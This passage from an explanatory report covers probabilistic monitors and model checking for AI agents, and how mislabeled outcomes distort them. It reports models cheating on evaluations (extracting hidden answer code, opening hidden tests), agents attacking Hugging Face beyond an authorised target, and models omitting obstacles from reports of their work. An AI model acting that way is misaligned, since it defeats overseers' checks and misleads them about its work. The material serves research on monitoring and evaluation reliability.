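On the household tasks, computing the probability took 430 milliseconds per decision on average, while the abstraction took 0.07 milliseconds. Because the model stays fixed, Wang and colleagues computed the probabilities for all states in advance and stored them. This reduced the overhead to 13 milliseconds with 8 abstract states, 28 milliseconds with 16, and less than 50 milliseconds with 32. Even with 32 states, the overhead is negligible next to the time a language model takes to choose an action.

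For driving, the overhead was about 101 milliseconds, or one control cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest checking only every ten cycles, or every 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. That interval is short enough for a warning that comes ten seconds before a violation. But at a threshold of 0.3, the average warning in scenario 3 came 0.34 seconds before the collision, so a monitor that checks once a second would often be too late.

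### When the current state is uncertain

ProbGuard assumes that its predicates are correct. It can check directly whether the simulated stove is on, but an agent that handles documents may have to rely on an imperfect classifier to tell whether a file contains personal data. Even whether the current state is unsafe is then uncertain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes how likely a proposed action is to violate a policy, given such errors.

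In one example, an agent uses a tool to remove sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and plans to send the combined file to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2. The tool fails with probability 0.1. The combined file is sensitive if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the tool failed.

If these events are independent, the second route has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272. If they are related, the worst case is that the tool fails only when A is sensitive and the two routes never occur together. The second route then has probability 0.1, and the probability of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 0.3 or more would allow the action under the first calculation and block it under the second.

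Finding the worst case exactly requires a linear program with a variable for every combination of facts, so its size grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller semidefinite program that tracks only the probabilities of single facts and of pairs. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case. The result can be higher, and the monitor may then block an action unnecessarily.

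They tested this on 197 runs from the terminal benchmark Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 runs of tool-using agents from ATBench, using only cases small enough for the exact calculation. At risk thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the method blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at most 1.7 per cent of its blocks were unnecessary. On Intercode, random sampling that assumed independence missed 30 to 40 per cent of the actions it should have blocked. The new method took an average of 221 milliseconds on Intercode and 303 on ATBench.

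The proof guarantees that the method blocks everything the exact calculation would block, so the informative results are the low number of unnecessary blocks and the speed. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the error probabilities for these tasks at random, and they added a final file-sending step to each Intercode run because the originals had none. The scores therefore measure agreement with the exact worst case under invented probabilities, not how many real leaks the monitor prevents.

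The method also covers only the run so far and the proposed action, whereas a reachability probability covers everything the agent might do later. The two could complement each other, one giving the risk that the current state is already unsafe and the other the risk of reaching an unsafe state later. On long runs that combine many files, however, the worst-case bound can rise to 1 even if each individual error is unlikely, and the monitor would then block everything.

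### Checking a policy before deployment

A model checker can also evaluate a language model's choices before deployment. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) starts with an MDP of the environment, written by hand in the PRISM language. A program describes the initial state to a language model in a prompt and converts the reply into an action. It adds the states that this action can lead to and repeats the process for each of them until there are no new states. Every reachable state then has exactly one action, so the result is a Markov chain, and Storm computes the probability of reaching a failure state.

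One environment is Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite corner, but it moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five small language models fell into a hole with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained with reinforcement learning.

The fifth model, Mistral, had a probability of 0 of falling into the water, but it never reaches the goal. Its Markov chain had only 4 reachable states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least 7 cells. The chain's 4 states and 10 transitions are exactly what results if the agent always chooses "up" and slides along the top row forever. The query covered only falling into the water, so it could not distinguish this behavior from success. A second query for the probability of reaching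 the goal would have returned 0.

The other two environments were a taxi task and a simple stock market. Three of the five models were certain to run out of fuel while driving the taxi, and one had a 0.15 probability of going bankrupt in the stock market. Querying the language models took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and did not finish the stock market within five hours.

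These probabilities have no sampling error, because the environment's transition probabilities are given and the language model's action in each state is fixed. That is a major advantage over a model learned from 30 traces, but it depends on conditions that most agents do not meet. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same action, and each prompt described only the current state. A coding agent usually samples its actions and bases them on the whole history, and nobody can specify in advance what every edit to a code base will do.

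The result also applies only to the tested combination of language model, prompt and program that reads the replies. If a developer rewords the prompt, the agent's actions may change and Storm has to check a new chain. Within these limits, the check covers every state the agent can reach in the model, including states that might never appear in a log. A runtime monitor can adapt its forecast to the current run, but ProbGuard and TriCEGAR depend on recorded runs to learn what may happen next.

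## Observations of wrongly recorded outcomes

In Frozen Lake, Gross and colleagues knew exactly which cells were holes, so the failure label could not be wrong. For most agents, the recorded outcome comes from a test suite, a judge or the agent's own report, and all of these are sometimes wrong. A model checker uses the labels without verifying them. If a third of the recorded successes are really failures, it still computes a precise probability, but that is the probability of a recorded success rather than a real one.

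### Correct work recorded as failure

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing problems from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue description and the code from before the fix. Its patch succeeds only if it passes hidden tests, some for the fix and others to check that everything else still works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent).

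The most common flaw, in 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, was a test that only a particular implementation could pass. In a problem from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A correct patch that uses another name fails with an import error. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered functions missing from the description. One such problem came from a change that fixed three issues in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of the issues, but the tests check all three.

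OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark's 500. An audit that starts from failures also gives little evidence of how often the tests accept bad patches.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken (27.4 per cent), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable as specified. This category is narrower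 than "broken", which also includes tasks that are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient.

Frontier models had nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent on the public tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task reaches only 70 per cent, so at least 10 points of the 80.3 must come from broken ones. Lenient tests are one explanation. The engineers judged them the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1 per cent. Copied answers are another explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

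Memory can have a similar effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed it knew the parameter from the release notes of the web framework Django. The success label is correct for that run, but a Markov chain learned from such runs would probably overestimate GPT-5.2's chance of success on private code it has never seen.

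### Cheating recorded as success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

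The time horizon depends heavily on how the evaluator scores these runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but relabelling alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

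The developer of a runtime monitor faces the same choice about how to count runs in which the agent cheats. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 succeed without cheating, 50 fail without cheating and 20 pass the tests by cheating. The success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if it counts as success and 37.5 per cent if the developer discards those runs. Discarding them assumes that, without cheating, the 20 runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 80. That may be wrong, because agents may cheat mostly on hard tasks. When METR discarded such runs, it had no data left for several informative long tasks.

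For a monitor, the first figure is usually the useful one, because an operator wants a working fix. If the log has a flag for cheating, an engineer can keep cheating apart from ordinary failure and ask for the probability of success without it:

```
P=? [ !"cheated" U "success" ]
```

The flag covers only the cheating that somebody detects. Any other cheating remains in the log as success.

### The effect on a computed probability

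Let *p* be the true probability of success, *s* the share of true successes that the log records as successes, and *f* the share of all other runs that it also records as successes. The recorded probability is

*q* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*).

With *s* = 0.95, *f* = 0.20 and *p* = 0.30, the probability of a recorded success is 0.285 + 0.140 = 0.425. A monitor that stops runs with less than a 0.4 chance of success would let this run continue, although its true chance is 0.30. About a third of the recorded successes are false, and collecting more traces only brings the estimate closer to 0.425.

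These error rates make an agent look better than it is when *p* is below 0.8 and worse when *p* is above 0.8. They also understate improvement. If the agent improves from 0.30 to 0.40, the recorded probability rises only from 0.425 to 0.50.

When the errors affect all runs equally, the forecasts shift but keep their order. For the bug-fixing agent that always writes fixes, the recorded probability of success is 0.689 from *Explore* instead of 0.652, and 0.771 from *Patched* instead of 0.761. The order can change if the errors depend on what the agent does. Suppose an agent that has opened the hidden tests passes them 90 per cent of the time but properly fixes the bug only 10 per cent of the time. The monitor would rate this state above *Patched* and would not intervene.

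A reward function computed from the same tests has the same errors. If a run earns 1 for passing the tests, its expected reward in the first example is also 0.425. Partial credit for each passing test would not help the correct pylint patch, because the import error prevents every test in that file from running. Errors in the reward may do more harm than errors in the label, because reinforcement learning would train an agent to open the hidden tests more often, while a monitor would only misjudge an agent that opens them.

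### How agents fail in recorded runs

Cemri and Pan (2025) present MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways in which systems of several cooperating language-model agents fail. They applied it to 1,642 traces. Five of the failure modes concern loops, stopping or checking, and the last column gives the outcome that a simple log would probably record for each:

| Failure mode | Share of failure labels | Likely recorded outcome |
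|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Exhausted, or a late success |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% | Exhausted |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Stopped, or success if the log trusts the agent |
| Little or no checking of the result | 8.2% | Success |
| Incorrect checking of the result | 9.1% | Success |

The shares for all 14 modes add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of the failure labels, not of the runs. The last three rows make up 23.5 per cent of the labels. In these cases the agent may well report that it finished the task, and a target set defined by that report would count the run as a success.

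MAST has no separate mode for an exhausted budget, so it doesn't give the share of failures that exhausted budgets account for. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, which includes token overruns, runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries. The catalogue comes from work on token budgets, so it shows that these failures happen in production but not what share of all failures they make up.

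A loop is also a poor definition of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to agents that carry out investigations, and reports repeated steps in more than half of both the successful and the failed traces of one model. Incorrect checking distinguished the outcomes much better, appearing in 66 per cent of failed traces and 14 per cent of successful ones. A developer who labelled every loop as a failure would therefore mislabel many successful runs. It makes more sense to record repetition in the state, where it can improve the forecast, and to count a loop as a failure only when the run exhausts its budget.

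Some failures produce no error that a flag could record. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a hard error signal. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which reviewed 900 traces, describes a typical case in which a model cannot find the item it needs and substitutes a plausible alternative. For example, an agent could refund the wrong customer because the right one is missing from the database, and still complete every step without an error.

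Groups of agents can also agree on a wrong answer. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs and allowed several labels per run. In 62.1 per cent, the agents kept a wrong framing of the problem after a correction, and in 59.6 per cent they agreed too early. Agreement between agents would therefore be a bad success condition, even though it would be easy to log.

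A single failure label can hide a simple cause, such as badly formatted output. In *MASLab* (2025), the multi-agent system AgentVerse ran on a small language model and often gave no answer because its output had the wrong format. Such errors caused more than half of the failures on two sets of questions and about a fifth of those on a third set. A monitor could respond to a format error by asking for the output again, but this would not help with a wrong answer.

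### Harms nobody listed and failures found later

A list of failures reflects the systems its makers studied. Cemri and Pan do not claim that MAST is complete, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found failure modes with no counterpart in it, which arise when agents work for different people and keep private information from one another. Three of MAST's modes, including repeated steps, presuppose a shared process and have no counterpart in the new list.

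Omitting an outcome from the target sets is worse than defining a category imprecisely, because the model checker cannot compute the probability of an outcome that has no label. If no label covers break-ins, a coding agent that breaks into an outside server and then commits a tested patch ends in *Success*. The formal checks on target sets don't detect this error, because the labels don't overlap and every ending has one.

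Developers often add a missing label after the harm has occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test based on that incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The label "outside the authorised target" is fairly broad and covers many harms without naming each one. A monitor could use a similar label for any contact with a server that is not on an approved list, but it would still miss harm done within the permitted scope, such as deleting the user's own files.

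Other failures are discovered only after the run. Suppose that one in ten of the bug-fixing agent's committed patches passes the tests but breaks something a month later. The real probability of success from *Explore* is then 0.587 instead of 0.652. If a monitor relearned its model every week from the latest runs, the model would never include these failures unless someone corrected the old labels.

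Some work has no quick test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, but a log could easily have recorded that the model delivered a complete design. The article also notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so switching from labels to rewards does not avoid the problem.

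### Checking the labels

The agent's own report is a weak basis for a label. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An independent check should help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two checks each accept 95 per cent of true successes and 20 per cent of other runs, and the log records a success only if both accept. The share of false successes in the earlier example then falls from 33 to about 9 per cent if the checks' errors are independent, but stays at 33 per cent if both run the same flawed tests.

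Cemri and Pan report that adding a verification step to a multi-agent system improved task success by 15.6 per cent. This shows that checking helps an agent do its work, but the figure does not measure whether the recorded outcomes became more accurate.

Human review has a mixed record. Three experts examined each problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, but the later audit still found 82 flawed ones. In the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' categories in only 74 per cent of cases. Using both kinds of reviewer seems worthwhile, because the engineers noticed far more of the lenient tests, which let false successes into a log.

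Some runs leave too little evidence for any verdict. In part of the PrefixGuard study, AI reviewers examined 500 failed runs to find out what had gone wrong. Huang and colleagues report that 224 runs showed at least one of five listed problems, 129 showed only other problems, and 147 could not be assessed. The reviewers knew that all 500 runs had failed, so these figures concern the causes of failure. But since the reviewers could not diagnose 29% of the runs even with that knowledge, it is reasonable to expect that some outcomes will be unclear too.

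Labelling unclear runs "unknown" keeps them in the data without guessing their outcomes. If the 20 suspicious runs in the earlier example were unclear instead of proven cheating, the developer could report a success rate between 30 and 50 per cent. In the Markov model, "unknown" becomes another absorbing state. A query for the probability of reaching "success" gives the lower end of the range, and a query for "success or unknown" gives the upper end.

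Reviewing a random sample can narrow the range. In the example with a recorded probability of 0.425, suppose a review finds that 67 per cent of recorded successes and 2.6 per cent of recorded failures are genuine successes. The corrected probability is 0.425 × 0.67 + 0.575 × 0.026, or 0.30. If the reviewers check 100 recorded successes, the 67 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, which adds about 4 points of uncertainty to the corrected probability. The sample has to include recorded successes, because an audit of failures alone would have missed most of the error here.

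The correction assumes that the reviewers are right. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds chose the main category of failure for each run, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They agreed better on where a run had gone wrong, with all three picking the same step in 74 per cent of cases and at least two in 96 per cent, so a majority vote would usually produce an answer. Deciding whether a run succeeded may be easier than explaining why it failed, but the study did not measure that.

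Language models can review many more runs than people can. The automatic annotator for MAST agreed with human labels 94 per cent of the time, but it missed 23 per cent of the failures that people had marked, and 17 per cent of the ones it reported were wrong. Overall agreement is probably so high because most of the 14 failure modes are absent from any given trace, so marking a mode "absent" is usually correct. *MAESTRO* also found that different language models disagreed about why a run had failed when given the same answer and definitions. Developers who use a language model to label thousands of runs would still need people to check a random sample of its labels.
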